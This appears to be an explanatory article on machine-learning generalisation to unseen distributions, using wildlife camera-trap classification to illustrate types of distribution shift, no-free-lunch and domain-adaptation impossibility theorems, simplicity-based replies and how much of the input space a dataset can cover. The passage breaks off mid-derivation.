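# Limits of data augmentation, added data and built-in structure for generalisation to unseen distributions

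## What is an unseen distribution, and how can a model be prepared for one?

In supervised machine learning, an algorithm fits a model to examples, each of which pairs an input (such as a photograph) with a label (such as the name of the animal in it). The model is then meant to label new inputs, and researchers call its accuracy on them generalisation. Most of the theory and most everyday testing assume that the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, but in practice they often don't. A model that did well in testing can start to make mistakes when a hospital changes its scanner or a camera is installed in a different forest. Research on generalisation to unseen distributions examines how much accuracy a model keeps after such a change and what a developer can do in advance to preserve it.

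Wildlife monitoring is a convenient example because many conditions change at once. Ecologists leave camera traps, which are triggered by heat or motion, in the wild for months and use a classifier to identify the species in the photographs. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying such changes, includes one with 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, covering 182 species. The goal is to train a classifier on photographs from existing cameras and then use it on photographs from cameras installed later. Lighting, colour, viewing angle, background and vegetation differ between cameras, as does how often each species appears.

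### Training and test distributions

A probability distribution over photographs and labels specifies how likely each pair $(x, y)$ is, where $x$ is a photograph and $y$ is the species in it. Training examples come from the training distribution, and the examples a model is given in use come from the test distribution. The standard assumption is that all of these examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution.

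Under that assumption there is a simple recipe for learning. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction, for instance 0 for the right species and 1 for a wrong one. The quantity of interest is the risk, the average loss over the whole distribution. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has the whole distribution, but the average over the $n$ training examples is available:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

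Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model $f$ for which this average is lowest. If the photographs come from many cameras, ERM pools them and ignores which camera took each one. With enough data for the model's flexibility, the training average comes close to the true risk under the training distribution, but not necessarily under any other, because the average includes only training examples.

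An ordinary test does not expose the problem either, because if an ecologist sets aside a random tenth of the photographs for testing, they come from the same cameras as the rest. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on photographs from ten camera locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on other days at those locations and on nine new locations. Its error was 19.06% at the old locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping the photographs to the animal reduced these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at the new locations was still more than twice as high. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of locations, so Beery and colleagues thought it unlikely to explain the gap.

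The problem persists in newer models. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained a small add-on to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on African camera-trap photographs. The resulting model was 84.77% accurate on African photographs and 16.17% accurate on American ones. The species also differ between the two collections, so the drop isn't purely an effect of the new place. Across the 201 camera-trap studies that Alsini (2026) reviewed in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, the measured drop ranged from six points to nearly seventy, and only 62% of the studies had tested beyond their training data.

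A single source or setting with its own distribution is a domain. Here each camera is one. Koh and colleagues write the training distribution as a mixture of domains,

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$$

where $P_d$ is the distribution at camera $d$ and $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is that camera's share of the data. The test distribution is the same sum with other shares. A camera installed next year has a share of zero in training and a positive share in use. Distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions, and an unseen distribution is one from which the learner had no data during training, with or without labels.

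### Which part of the distribution changes

The joint probability of a photograph $x$ and its label $y$ factors in two ways: $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. The common names for shifts depend on which factor changes and which stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives a small example of each kind of shift.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. For example, a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs may have to classify cartoons of them, using the same two labels. The same kind of shift occurs in camera-trap images when a new camera uses an infrared flash, which turns its night pictures grey but doesn't change the correct label for a bobcat.

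In label shift, the converse case, the frequency of each label changes, but the inputs with a given label look the same as before. During an epidemic, for example, far more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms. Similarly, a wildlife camera may photograph more wildebeest during a migration, but wildebeest look the same as before.

The remaining kind, concept shift, is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, so that the same input has a different correct label. Americans in different regions use different words for the same soft drink, and a system that learned one region's word will be wrong in a region that uses another.

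Different kinds of shift usually occur together, and they can occur at a single site. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 fixed cameras, each for at least six months. The vegetation and light behind the animals changed with the seasons, which is covariate shift, and so did the mix of species. To measure the change in species, they took each species' share of the photographs in one interval (about a month), subtracted its share in the next, and added up the absolute differences. The result is 0 if the mix stays the same and 2 if all the species are replaced by others. It averages 0.12 at one camera they show and 0.77 at another. The effect on accuracy also varies from camera to camera. Without any further training, BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on biological images, was right more than 90%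 of the time at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% of the time at another 162.

### Three cases

These names don't indicate whether the training data contained anything like the new inputs, which matters a good deal in practice. The relevant idea is a distribution's support, the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability.

Suppose snow appears in 2% of the training photographs and 40% of those at a new site, and nothing else differs. A developer who knew this could give each snowy photograph a weight of 20 in training and each of the others a weight of about 0.6, and the weighted average loss would then estimate the risk at the new site. In general, an input's weight is its probability under the test distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. Dive into Deep Learning notes that the method needs every test input to have had some chance of occurring in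 training. If the training data had no snow at all, the divisor would be zero, and reweighting could not supply the missing examples.

No two photographs are identical pixel by pixel, so support is more useful when applied to factors of variation, the properties in which inputs differ, such as species, background, time of day and camera angle. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) model distribution shift with such factors in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. In their model, the process that turns a combination of factor values into an image stays fixed, and only the probabilities of the combinations differ between training and use. This leads to three cases, given here in slightly adapted form.

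In the mildest kind of shift, familiar values appear in new proportions. The training cameras took mostly daytime pictures and a few at night, while the new camera, beside a waterhole that animals visit after dark, takes mostly night pictures. Everything at the new site has some precedent in the training data, though perhaps not much. Wiles and colleagues call this low-data drift. When the proportions of whole domains change, Koh and colleagues call it subpopulation shift.

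Then there are new combinations of familiar values. The training photographs show coyotes in scrub and hares in snow, and the new site has a coyote in snow. A toy example in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes the difficulty plain. The training set holds only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. Every shape and every colour is there, but only three of the nine possible pairs, and a model that had learned to name the colour and ignore the shape would make no mistakes in training. It would call a red heart a square. (With more factors the number of combinations multiplies, and so does the number missing.)

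The colour in that example is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in training but may not hold elsewhere. In the stock illustration, Beery and colleagues gave a commercial image recogniser a cow in a pasture, which it labelled correctly, and a cow on a beach, for which its top labels included "Beach" and "Seashore" but no cow. Whether a cow on sand is a new combination depends on how strong the link is. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, imagines one country where 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture and another where 90% do. Cows on sand are then rare but present, and a test set full of them is a case of new proportions. A cow on sand would be a new combination only if the figure were 100%. The literature tends to use "spurious correlation" for both cases.

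The last category is values outside the training range. All the training cameras pointed horizontally or up to thirty degrees downward, and the new one points straight down from a branch. Wiles and colleagues define a broader category, "unseen data shift", which includes any value absent from training. Their definition would include a tilt of fifteen degrees if the training cameras had tilts of only ten and twenty. It seems better to treat such gaps separately, because a model may be able to interpolate between two training values but have no basis for predictions beyond the range. Some factors, such as vegetation type, have no order and therefore no range, so any value of theirs absent from training belongs in this last category.

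Which of these cases a photograph falls into depends on which factors one lists. A photograph of a coyote in snow at dusk, seen from behind, may be familiar if one lists only the animal and the background, but unfamiliar if one also lists the time of day and the viewpoint.

### What the learner may see beforehand

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes domain adaptation from domain generalisation by the data the learner has. In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled data from the training domains and unlabelled data from the test domain, while in domain generalisation it has only the labelled training data.

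If the ecologists put up a new camera, collect its memory card after a month and retrain the classifier with those unlabelled pictures, they are doing adaptation. They could, for example, train a second classifier to tell the new camera's photographs from the old ones and use its output to calculate the weights needed in the snow example. If they have to finish the classifier before the camera goes up, they are doing generalisation, and the camera's distribution is fully unseen. The tests by Jeon and colleagues fall in between, because a model may train on labelled photographs from a site's past but is always tested on photographs from the next interval.

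It also has to be clear what doing well means. One option is the average error over new domains, which is what Koh and colleagues typically use when the test domains are new; when the domains are old and only their shares have changed, they typically look at the worst one. Arjovsky mostly uses a stricter measure,

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

the risk in the worst of all the environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ the model could meet ("environment" is his word for a domain, and OOD stands for "out of distribution"). A classifier that fails completely at one site in fifty looks fine by the first measure and terrible by the second.

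### Three routes

A developer who has no data from the test domain has to assume that something stays the same between it and the training domains. Every method needs such an assumption, because no model can be prepared for an arbitrary change, such as one where the photographs stay the same but the correct label for every cat becomes "dog". Data augmentation, added data and built-in structure are three common ways of preparing a model, and each supplies an assumption about what can change without changing the label.

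Data augmentation alters the photographs the developer already has. Beery and colleagues cropped theirs at random, mirrored them left to right and distorted their colours, but kept the species labels. Mirroring assumes that left and right make no difference to the label, which is true of coyotes but not of arrows on road signs. Some studies in Alsini's review also paste animals onto varied backgrounds, which assumes that the scenery can change without changing the species. In learned augmentation, a second model redraws a picture with one factor changed, for example to look as if another camera had taken it. Wiles and colleagues treat all of these as approximations to the real process that turns factor values into images.

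Adding sources means training on photographs from more sites, seasons and cameras. The camera-trap training set in *WILDS* covers more than 200 cameras for this reason. The developer doesn't have to specify which changes are harmless, because the photographs include coyotes in scrub, in fog and under an infrared flash, all with the same label. This approach assumes that new sites will differ from the known ones in much the same ways as the known ones differ from each other, and that the people who labelled the different collections meant the same thing by "coyote".

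Structural bias puts the assumption into the model itself, through its architecture, input encoding or training objective. For example, a developer can build a classifier on the assumption that an animal's position in the frame doesn't indicate its species. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of the picture. If the next step keeps only each detector's strongest response, wherever it occurred, then moving the animal sideways leaves the output unchanged, apart from edge effects. Augmentation could convey the same assumption through shifted copies of each photograph, but the network would have to learn from those copies what the architecture builds in.

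Developers usually combine the routes. Beery and colleagues tested a classifier at new locations. It was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and then trained on cropped, mirrored and recoloured images of animals from ten camera sites. Its error at a new site depends on all these choices, so nobody can tell from the error alone which of the assumptions failed.

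## Why can no learner be accurate under every shift?

In learning theory, a learner is any fixed procedure that turns labelled examples into a predictor, a rule that gives a label for every possible input. Training a neural network by ERM is a learner, and so is ignoring the examples and labelling every animal a coyote. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and, separately, Schaffer proved limits on what any learner can achieve. Researchers now call such results no-free-lunch theorems, and Wolpert's best-known version dates from 1996. The original theorems concern inputs missing from the training data rather than distribution shift, but after a severe enough shift, those may be the only inputs a model receives.

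### Five labels for eight inputs

Suppose a camera-trap classifier receives only three facts about a photograph: whether the animal is large or small, whether the background is scrub or snow, and whether it is day or night. That makes $2^3 = 8$ possible inputs. Each input always has the same label, either "coyote" or "not coyote", so there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to label all eight.

The ecologists have labels for five of the eight inputs. Small animals appeared in all four settings and were never coyotes, and the large animal photographed in scrub by day was a coyote. They have no picture of a large animal in scrub at night, in snow by day or in snow at night. Of the 256 labellings, $2^3 = 8$ agree with the five known labels, one for each way of filling in the three missing labels. The table shows how many mistakes two predictors would make on the missing inputs. The size rule labels every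 large animal a coyote, while the narrow rule does so only in scrub by day.

| Large, scrub, night | Large, snow, day | Large, snow, night | Errors of the size rule | Errors of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coyote | coyote | coyote | 0 | 3 |
| coyote | coyote | not | 1 | 2 |
| coyote | not | coyote | 1 | 2 |
| not | coyote | coyote | 1 | 2 |
| coyote | not | not | 2 | 1 |
| not | coyote | not | 2 | 1 |
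| not | not | coyote | 2 | 1 |
| not | not | not | 3 | 0 |

Each column of errors adds up to 12, an average of 1.5 per labelling. Any other predictor would have the same average, because whatever it answers for a missing input, four of the eight labellings agree with it and four don't. Each missing input therefore adds four errors to the total. A learner can only pick a predictor, so no learner can average fewer than 1.5 errors. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses a similar table, about bowls of oatmeal, to explain Wolpert's result.

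The general proof is hardly longer. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a compact version. Let $f$ be the true labelling, let $Y$ be the set of labels, and suppose that all labellings are equally likely. Then for any input $x$ outside the training set $S$,

$$P(f(x) = y \mid f \text{ on } S) = P(f(x) = y) = \frac{1}{|Y|}$$

Knowing some labels does not change the probabilities of the unknown ones. Every learner therefore has an expected error of $(|Y|-1)/|Y|$ on the unseen inputs, which is 50% for two labels and would be 99.5% for the 182 species in the *WILDS* camera-trap data.

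Wolpert's own theorem also allows noisy labels, and he insisted on measuring error only on inputs outside the training set. Most of learning theory averages over all inputs, including those the learner has seen. The two measures are the same when the test distribution never produces an input from the training set. For example, at a site where the only animals are large ones in snow, all of the classifier's errors are on unseen inputs.

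Wolpert concluded from his theorem that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In cross-validation, a standard practice, researchers hold back some of the data and choose whichever method does best on it. By his reasoning, always choosing the method that does worst would be equally justified.

### A version that needs no average

That conclusion depends on giving every labelling equal weight. A theorem in *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) avoids this assumption. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald present it, if the number of training examples is at most half the number of possible inputs, then for every learner there is a distribution on which its expected error is at least 1/4, even though some other learner makes no errors on that distribution.

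Suppose there are $2m$ equally likely inputs and the learner sees $m$ examples. At least half of the inputs are missing from its training data. Averaged over all labellings, it gets half of the missing ones wrong, so its average error is at least $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$. At least one labelling must therefore give an error of at least $\tfrac{1}{4}$. A second learner that always outputs that labelling, whatever data it receives, would make no errors on it. The proof uses a uniform average over labellings, but the conclusion is only that a bad case exists. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives the theorem in a form that a computer can check.

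The training and test examples in this theorem come from the same distribution. The learner fails because it has seen too few examples from it, and more would eventually help. When the distribution changes, more examples from the old one may not help.

### Two worlds with the same training data

In one possible world, the large animals at a snowy new site are coyotes. In another, they are lynxes, so the correct label is "not coyote". The training cameras have never photographed a large animal in snow, and everything they have photographed is the same in both worlds.

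A learner receives the same data in either world, so it returns the same predictor $h$. On each photograph of a large animal in snow, $h$ is right in one world and wrong in the other. If the new site has only such photographs, then

$$\text{Err}_{\text{coyote}}(h) + \text{Err}_{\text{lynx}}(h) = 1$$

and the error in at least one of the worlds is 50% or more. A million further photographs from the old cameras would leave this sum unchanged. So would a better algorithm, since the equation holds for any $h$.

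This label-flip argument is more useful than Wolpert's for thinking about shift because it doesn't depend on how likely each possible labelling is. It needs only two labellings that fit the training data equally well but differ on the test distribution.

### Unlabelled photographs from the new site

In domain adaptation, the learner also has unlabelled photographs from the new site. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines when that is enough, allowing arbitrarily large samples from both the training distribution $Q$ and the test distribution $P$. It considers three assumptions that researchers commonly made about such problems.

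One is covariate shift, in which the relation between input and label stays the same. Another is that the inputs have similar distributions, which they measure by

$$d(Q_X, P_X) = 2 \sup_{A} |Q_X(A) - P_X(A)|$$

Here $Q_X$ and $P_X$ are the distributions of the inputs without their labels, and $A$ ranges over the sets on which two predictors in the learner's class $H$ disagree. The remaining assumption is that a single predictor in $H$ would do well in both places, so that

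$$\lambda = \inf_{h \in H} \left[\text{Err}_Q(h) + \text{Err}_P(h)\right]$$

is small. Similar inputs and a small $\lambda$ do suffice together. Covariate shift combined with only one of them does not. For every learner and every pair of sample sizes, there is then a case that satisfies both assumptions and in which the learner's error is at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/2.

In the counterexamples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each predictor in $H$ outputs 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. For covariate shift with similar inputs, the training distribution lies on the odd multiples of a small step and the test distribution on the even multiples. The points interleave, so any interval contains nearly the same share of each distribution, and the distance $d$ approaches zero as the step shrinks. But no number belongs to both distributions, so covariate shift holds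 however the even multiples are labelled. The odd multiples all have label 0. The even multiples may all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the unlabelled sample looks the same in both cases.

A person shown the odd points would guess 0 for the even ones, but only by also assuming that nearby inputs tend to have the same label, which isn't part of covariate shift. The same problem arises with real data. Ben-David and colleagues note that when the set of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, so any labels are consistent with covariate shift. For an ecologist, covariate shift alone is therefore a very weak assumption.

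In an example of covariate shift with a small $\lambda$, the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9 and label 1 above 0.9. The test inputs all lie above 0.9. ERM chooses a threshold of 0.7, which gets only the top tenth of the training inputs wrong. If the test labels are 1, ERM gets every test input wrong, while reweighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs, gets them all right. If the test labels are 0, ERM gets every test input right and reweighting gets them all wrong. In both cases some threshold has a combined training and test error of at most 0.2, so $\lambda$ is small. To make both cases obey covariate shift, Ben-David and colleagues interleave the training and test points within the top tenth, as before.

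A developer with this data cannot know whether reweighting will fix the model or ruin it. Requiring every test input to have some chance of occurring in training does not help much. For any sample size, that chance can be so small that the training sample will almost certainly miss the relevant inputs.

### When the training region keeps growing

So far the training region has stayed fixed, but in practice developers keep extending it, and a learner might eventually see enough to work out the rest. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how far the region has to extend. One of its motivating examples is a model that has learned to add five-digit numbers perfectly but may still fail on six-digit ones.

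They take an infinite set of inputs $\Omega$ that one could list one by one, a class $H$ of candidate rules with yes-or-no answers, and a true rule $f$ that belongs to $H$. The learner knows $H$ but not $f$. It observes a sequence of finite regions

$$\emptyset = X_0 \subsetneq X_1 \subsetneq X_2 \subsetneq \cdots, \qquad \bigcup_n X_n = \Omega$$

which they call a hierarchy and which amounts to an order of revealing the inputs. At stage $n$ the learner has the correct answer for everything in $X_n$, without noise or gaps. It succeeds if from some stage onwards it returns exactly $f$, correct on every input in $\Omega$.

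Whether such a stage exists depends on what it may vary with. For classes of more than two rules, the conditions are as follows.

| The stage may depend on | Some learner succeeds exactly when |
|---|---|
| the true rule and the order | the class of rules is countable |
| the order, but not the true rule | the class of rules is finite |
| the true rule, but not the order | the set of inputs is finite |
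| neither | the set of inputs is finite |

A countable class is one whose members can be put in a numbered list, as all computer programs can. The learner goes down the list and returns the first rule that fits everything observed so far. Each wrong rule above $f$ on the list gives a wrong answer somewhere, so the learner eventually discards it. However, the learner may never be able to tell that it has reached $f$. Suppose the candidates are "always no" and, for each input, "yes for that input only". If the truth is "always no", a learner that starts with that guess is right from the beginning, but after any finite number of observations, the answer for some unseen input could still be "yes".

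If the class of rules is finite, every pair of rules will have disagreed on some observed input by some stage, and only one rule can then fit the observations. No single stage can separate all the rules in an infinite class, because a region of $k$ inputs has only $2^k$ possible labellings.

If the set of inputs is infinite, no single stage works for every order. Yang and colleagues also state this as a no-free-lunch theorem. For any class of more than two rules and any number $M$, there is an order of revealing inputs one at a time in which every learner still fails on some rule in the class after seeing $M$ inputs.

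For example, a learner might have to work out which of three rules about whole numbers is true: "is even", "is divisible by 4" or "is divisible by 3". If it sees the numbers in the usual order, the answers for 1, 2 and 3 are enough to identify the rule. But if it sees a million odd numbers first, it may still have to guess between "is even" and "is divisible by 4", because the answer for every odd number is "no" under both rules.

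Such a pair always exists. On each input, at least two of any three yes-or-no rules must agree. Three rules form only three pairs and $\Omega$ is infinite, so at least one pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. An unfavourable order can begin with any number of those inputs.

Three candidate labellings are enough to make learning fail here, whereas in the textbook theorem it fails because there are so many. The difficulty in this case comes entirely from which inputs are revealed first, so a guarantee for one order doesn't carry over to another. For example, the proven bounds for length generalisation, where a model trains on short inputs and has to handle longer ones, don't imply anything about training on easy theorems and testing on hard ones.

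The theorem assumes a worst-case order, and no adversary chooses the order of the ecologists' photographs. But people don't usually collect data in a random order either. They tend to start with what is cheap and accessible, so a distinction that appears only at remote sites in winter can be missing from the data for a long time.

### Being right everywhere and being right on average

Exact identification can be a much stricter standard than high accuracy. An ecologist would be satisfied with 95% accuracy and wouldn't need proof that the classifier is right on every possible photograph. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for exactly one unknown input and "no" for all others. A learner that answers "no" until it sees the exception makes at most one mistake in the whole sequence, but no fixed number of examples is enough to identify the rule in every case.

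Yang and colleagues therefore also consider approximate success. Fix the order and a test distribution $P$, and let the learner return any predictor that agrees with the labels it has seen. Its error is then at most

$$P(\Omega \setminus X_n)$$

the probability that a test input lies outside the observed region. This falls to zero as the region grows, whatever the class of rules. It is a real guarantee, but it has nothing to do with extrapolation. The error becomes small because hardly any test inputs are still unseen, and the bound allows the learner to be wrong on every one that is.

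If the guarantee must hold for every order, approximate success is also impossible, at least when $P$ gives every input nonzero probability. Suppose two rules $f$ and $g$ agree on infinitely many inputs but differ on an input drawn from $P$ with probability $\Delta$. By the same label-flip argument, as long as the learner has seen only inputs on which they agree, its error under one of the two rules is at least $\Delta/2$.

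How much that matters depends on $\Delta$. The rules "is even" and "is divisible by 4" differ on numbers such as 2, 6 and 10. If these numbers make up a quarter of the test inputs, the learner may be unable to get its error below 12.5%. If they make up one in a thousand, the proof guarantees only that the error is at least 0.05%, which most developers would accept. So the theorem for approximate success rules out a guarantee of arbitrarily small error under every order, but it doesn't show that the error will be large.

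Yang and colleagues find the same division when training examples are drawn at random. If the training distribution gives every input some probability and the class of rules is finite, a large enough sample suffices. If the distribution leaves some inputs out, a learner can fail however many examples it has, even when the distribution covers infinitely many inputs.

### The reply from simplicity

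Many researchers think the no-free-lunch theorems have little bearing on practice, mainly for the good reason that real problems are not drawn at random from the set of all conceivable problems. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the sky, which people have called blue for the last thousand years. If all sequences of sky colours were equally likely, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) dismisses the equal-likelihood assumption as absurd for any real situation.

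*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) develops this complaint into a detailed argument using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A million ones in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them. The probability that a random string of $n$ bits has complexity $n - k$ or less is at most $2^{1-k}$. The chance that a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string can produce it is therefore less than one in a million.

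If real labels were like this, nobody could compress them. Goldblum and colleagues show that trained models can be used to compress them. When a model predicts the labels well, one can store a compressed copy of the model and the corrections for its mistakes instead of the full list of labels. For most of the tables of data they tried, and for two standard collections of small photographs, this took far less space than the full list. That rules out, with extremely high confidence, that the labels are a uniform random draw.

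They also argue that neural networks have a matching preference for simplicity. They converted tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into images, with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks predicted well, even though they are designed for photographs and these images had no spatial structure to use. In another experiment, they gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, number sequences produced by short arithmetic formulas. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula became more complex. Even language models with random, untrained parameters favoured simple sequences.

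A bound connects simplicity to accuracy. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R$ is the true risk, $\hat{R}$ is the average error on the training examples and $C$ is a version of the Kolmogorov complexity of the predictor $h$. Take a predictor that needs 1,000 bits and a training set of 100,000 examples. With 95% confidence, its true error is at most about six percentage points above its training error, no matter how many other predictors the learner could have chosen. By similar arithmetic, a developer who used 20,000 held-back examples to choose among 100 million models could expect the winner's error on new data to be within 3.4 points of its error on those examples. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single flexible learner with a mild preference for simple solutions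 can serve a wide range of fields. In their view, the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in discussions of which assumptions to build into a model.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that all algorithms are equivalent. Wolpert himself said that he was making no claim about practice, and held that anyone who uses an algorithm must justify expecting it to suit the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must also justify his uniform average, and never did. They still accept that no learner that uses only data succeeds in every situation where some other learner would, a weaker claim that also follows from the textbook theorem. A preference for simplicity doesn't contradict this, because it is itself an assumption, though an unusually broad and well-supported one.

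The reply is harder to apply to distribution shift, because the risk $R$ in the bound is the risk under the distribution that produced the training examples, and the held-back examples come from that distribution too. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a learner can't learn and test samples that lie outside the training distribution, and their argument is about the unlearnable problems.

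Lattimore and Hutter, who favour simplicity, give an example in which the simplest rule fails on new inputs. The inputs are the sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit, which is a highly structured rule. The training set is the first eight strings, which all begin with 0 and so have the label 0. The simplest rule that fits them is "always 0", and it is wrong on all eight of the others. The bound is still correct here. The rule is very short and makes no training errors, and it would make no errors on further strings from the first half.

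If a coin toss decides which strings go into the training set, the same learner will very likely find the true rule. The learner in this example therefore fails because of how the training inputs were chosen, even though the world is simple and the learner has the right preference. Lattimore and Hutter think even the best algorithm is unlikely to do well without good training data, although they assume throughout that simpler problems are more probable.

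Simplicity is also a weak guide when the competing rules are all simple. "Large animals are coyotes" is a little shorter than "large animals in scrub are coyotes", so a learner that prefers short rules will choose it. That guess is reasonable, but it fails if the large animals in the snow are lynxes. In the toy training set of red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, naming the colour may well take a shorter program than naming the shape, so a preference for simplicity could lead the learner to the spurious correlation. The choice of programming language also changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which hardly matters for long strings of data but can decide the outcome when two rules differ by only a few bits.

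Yang and colleagues show that ranking the rules by complexity doesn't remove the dependence on order either. Suppose the class is infinite but has only finitely many rules up to each level of complexity. For any rate of growth, there is some order for which the training region needed to identify every rule up to complexity $s$ grows faster than that rate as $s$ increases.

### What an assumption has to supply

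None of these theorems rules out accuracy under a particular shift that a developer has reason to expect. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that, in general, a learning method such as ERM can be justified relative to the set of predictors it chooses from, but no such set has an absolute justification. For an unseen distribution, the developer also needs a reason to think that the observed inputs carry information about the unobserved ones.

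Arjovsky wants assumptions that are weak enough to hold at least approximately in real problems, but strong enough to improve generalisation when they hold. Ben-David and colleagues add that an expert in the field should be able to judge whether an assumption holds, which seems difficult for a condition like a small $\lambda$.

The right assumption can make a hard problem easy even when there are infinitely many candidate rules. In an example from Yang and colleagues, each rule labels as "yes" exactly the points on one line $y = at + b$, where $a$, $b$ and $t$ are whole numbers. If points can be revealed in any order, the learner may first see any number of points that lie on none of the remaining candidate lines and so rule none of them out. But if the learner can assume that it will see only points on the true line, any two different points identify that line, because two different lines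 cross at most once.

The ecologists are in a similar position with their eight inputs. Suppose they assume that the background never affects the label. A large animal in snow by day must then be a coyote, like the one in scrub by day, and large animals at night must have the same label in snow as in scrub. This leaves only two of the eight labellings, and one labelled photograph of a large animal in scrub at night would be enough to choose between them. But if the animals in the snow are lynxes, the classifier will mislabel them in daylight, and no photograph from the scrub could have revealed the mistake.

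## How much of the space of real inputs can a dataset cover?

In the example with large and small animals, three facts with two values each gave eight possible inputs, and the ecologists had labels for five of them. Real photographs differ in many more ways. Suppose the ecologists describe each picture by ten factors, such as species, background, weather, time of day, pose and distance from the camera, and divide each factor into ten values. That makes 100 values in total. There are 45 ways to choose two factors, each with 100 pairs of values, which makes 4,500 pairs. There are $10^{10}$, or ten billion, full combinations with one value for every factor.

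Coverage is the share of values, pairs or full combinations that occur in the training data, and it depends heavily on which of these one counts. Every photograph shows one value of each factor, so ten well-chosen photographs could include all 100 values. If all combinations are equally likely, a thousand random photographs would probably include every pair. Each pair has a 1% chance of appearing in any one photograph, so the expected number missing is $4{,}500 \times 0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.2.

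Covering every combination of the factors takes at least ten billion photographs. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, could cover at most 4% of the combinations. The leading models that match images with text train on five to ten billion images, according to *GoldiCLIP* (2026). Ten billion images would be just enough if all of them were camera-trap pictures and no two showed the same combination. An eleventh factor would raise the requirement to 100 billion.

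Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, give a more extreme count. A graphics program that draws a single object might have 13 parameters for camera position, lighting, texture and so on. With 1,000 values for each, it could draw $10^{39}$ different images, while a person who sees 30 images a second sees only about a billion a year. They point out that a finite test set can't cover all these images any more than a training set can. They also describe a detector whose performance varied widely when only two factors changed. Its average precision (a score from 0 to 1) on computer-generated pictures of a sofa varied between 0.1 and 1.0 as the camera moved around and above the sofa, perhaps because the training photographs favoured certain viewpoints.

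### What the count assumes

The figure of $10^{39}$ comes from counting separate values of each parameter, but camera angle and brightness are continuous. A thousand directions around a full circle are about a third of a degree apart, and pictures from neighbouring directions look almost the same. With ten values per parameter, the same program produces $10^{13}$ images, which is still a thousand times more than the largest of these training sets. The counts of $10^{39}$ and $10^{13}$ differ only in how finely they divide each parameter, and the right division depends on how well a model can interpolate.

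The count also assumes that every value can occur with every other, but polar bears don't live in deserts and it doesn't snow in hot weather. If such constraints meant that the value of each factor left only three possible values for the next, the ecologists would have $10 \times 3^9 = 196{,}830$ combinations instead of ten billion. Yuille and Liu think that medical imaging may escape the combinatorial explosion because the context varies so little. The pancreas, for example, is always close to the duodenum. It is harder to know which combinations to rule out for camera traps, because a combination that is missing from the data may be impossible or merely rare.

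Some combinations are possible but irrelevant to the task. If the developer builds in the assumption that the weather never affects the label, as with the background in the eight-input example, the learner can ignore the weather, and the number of combinations falls to a tenth.

The remaining assumption, that the developer has listed all the factors, makes the count too low. A dataset could cover every combination on the ecologists' list and still contain no photographs taken through a dirty lens. Each additional factor multiplies the count, so ten billion illustrates how quickly it grows rather than estimating how many kinds of photograph exist.

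### How often is a new input of an unseen kind?

Real combinations are far from equally common, and a missing one matters little if it almost never occurs. A more useful quantity is therefore the probability that the next input will be of a kind absent from the training data. Suppose an input is of kind $i$ with probability $p_i$. After $n$ independent draws, kind $i$ is still missing with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, and the next draw is of that kind with probability $p_i$. Multiplying these and adding up over all kinds gives

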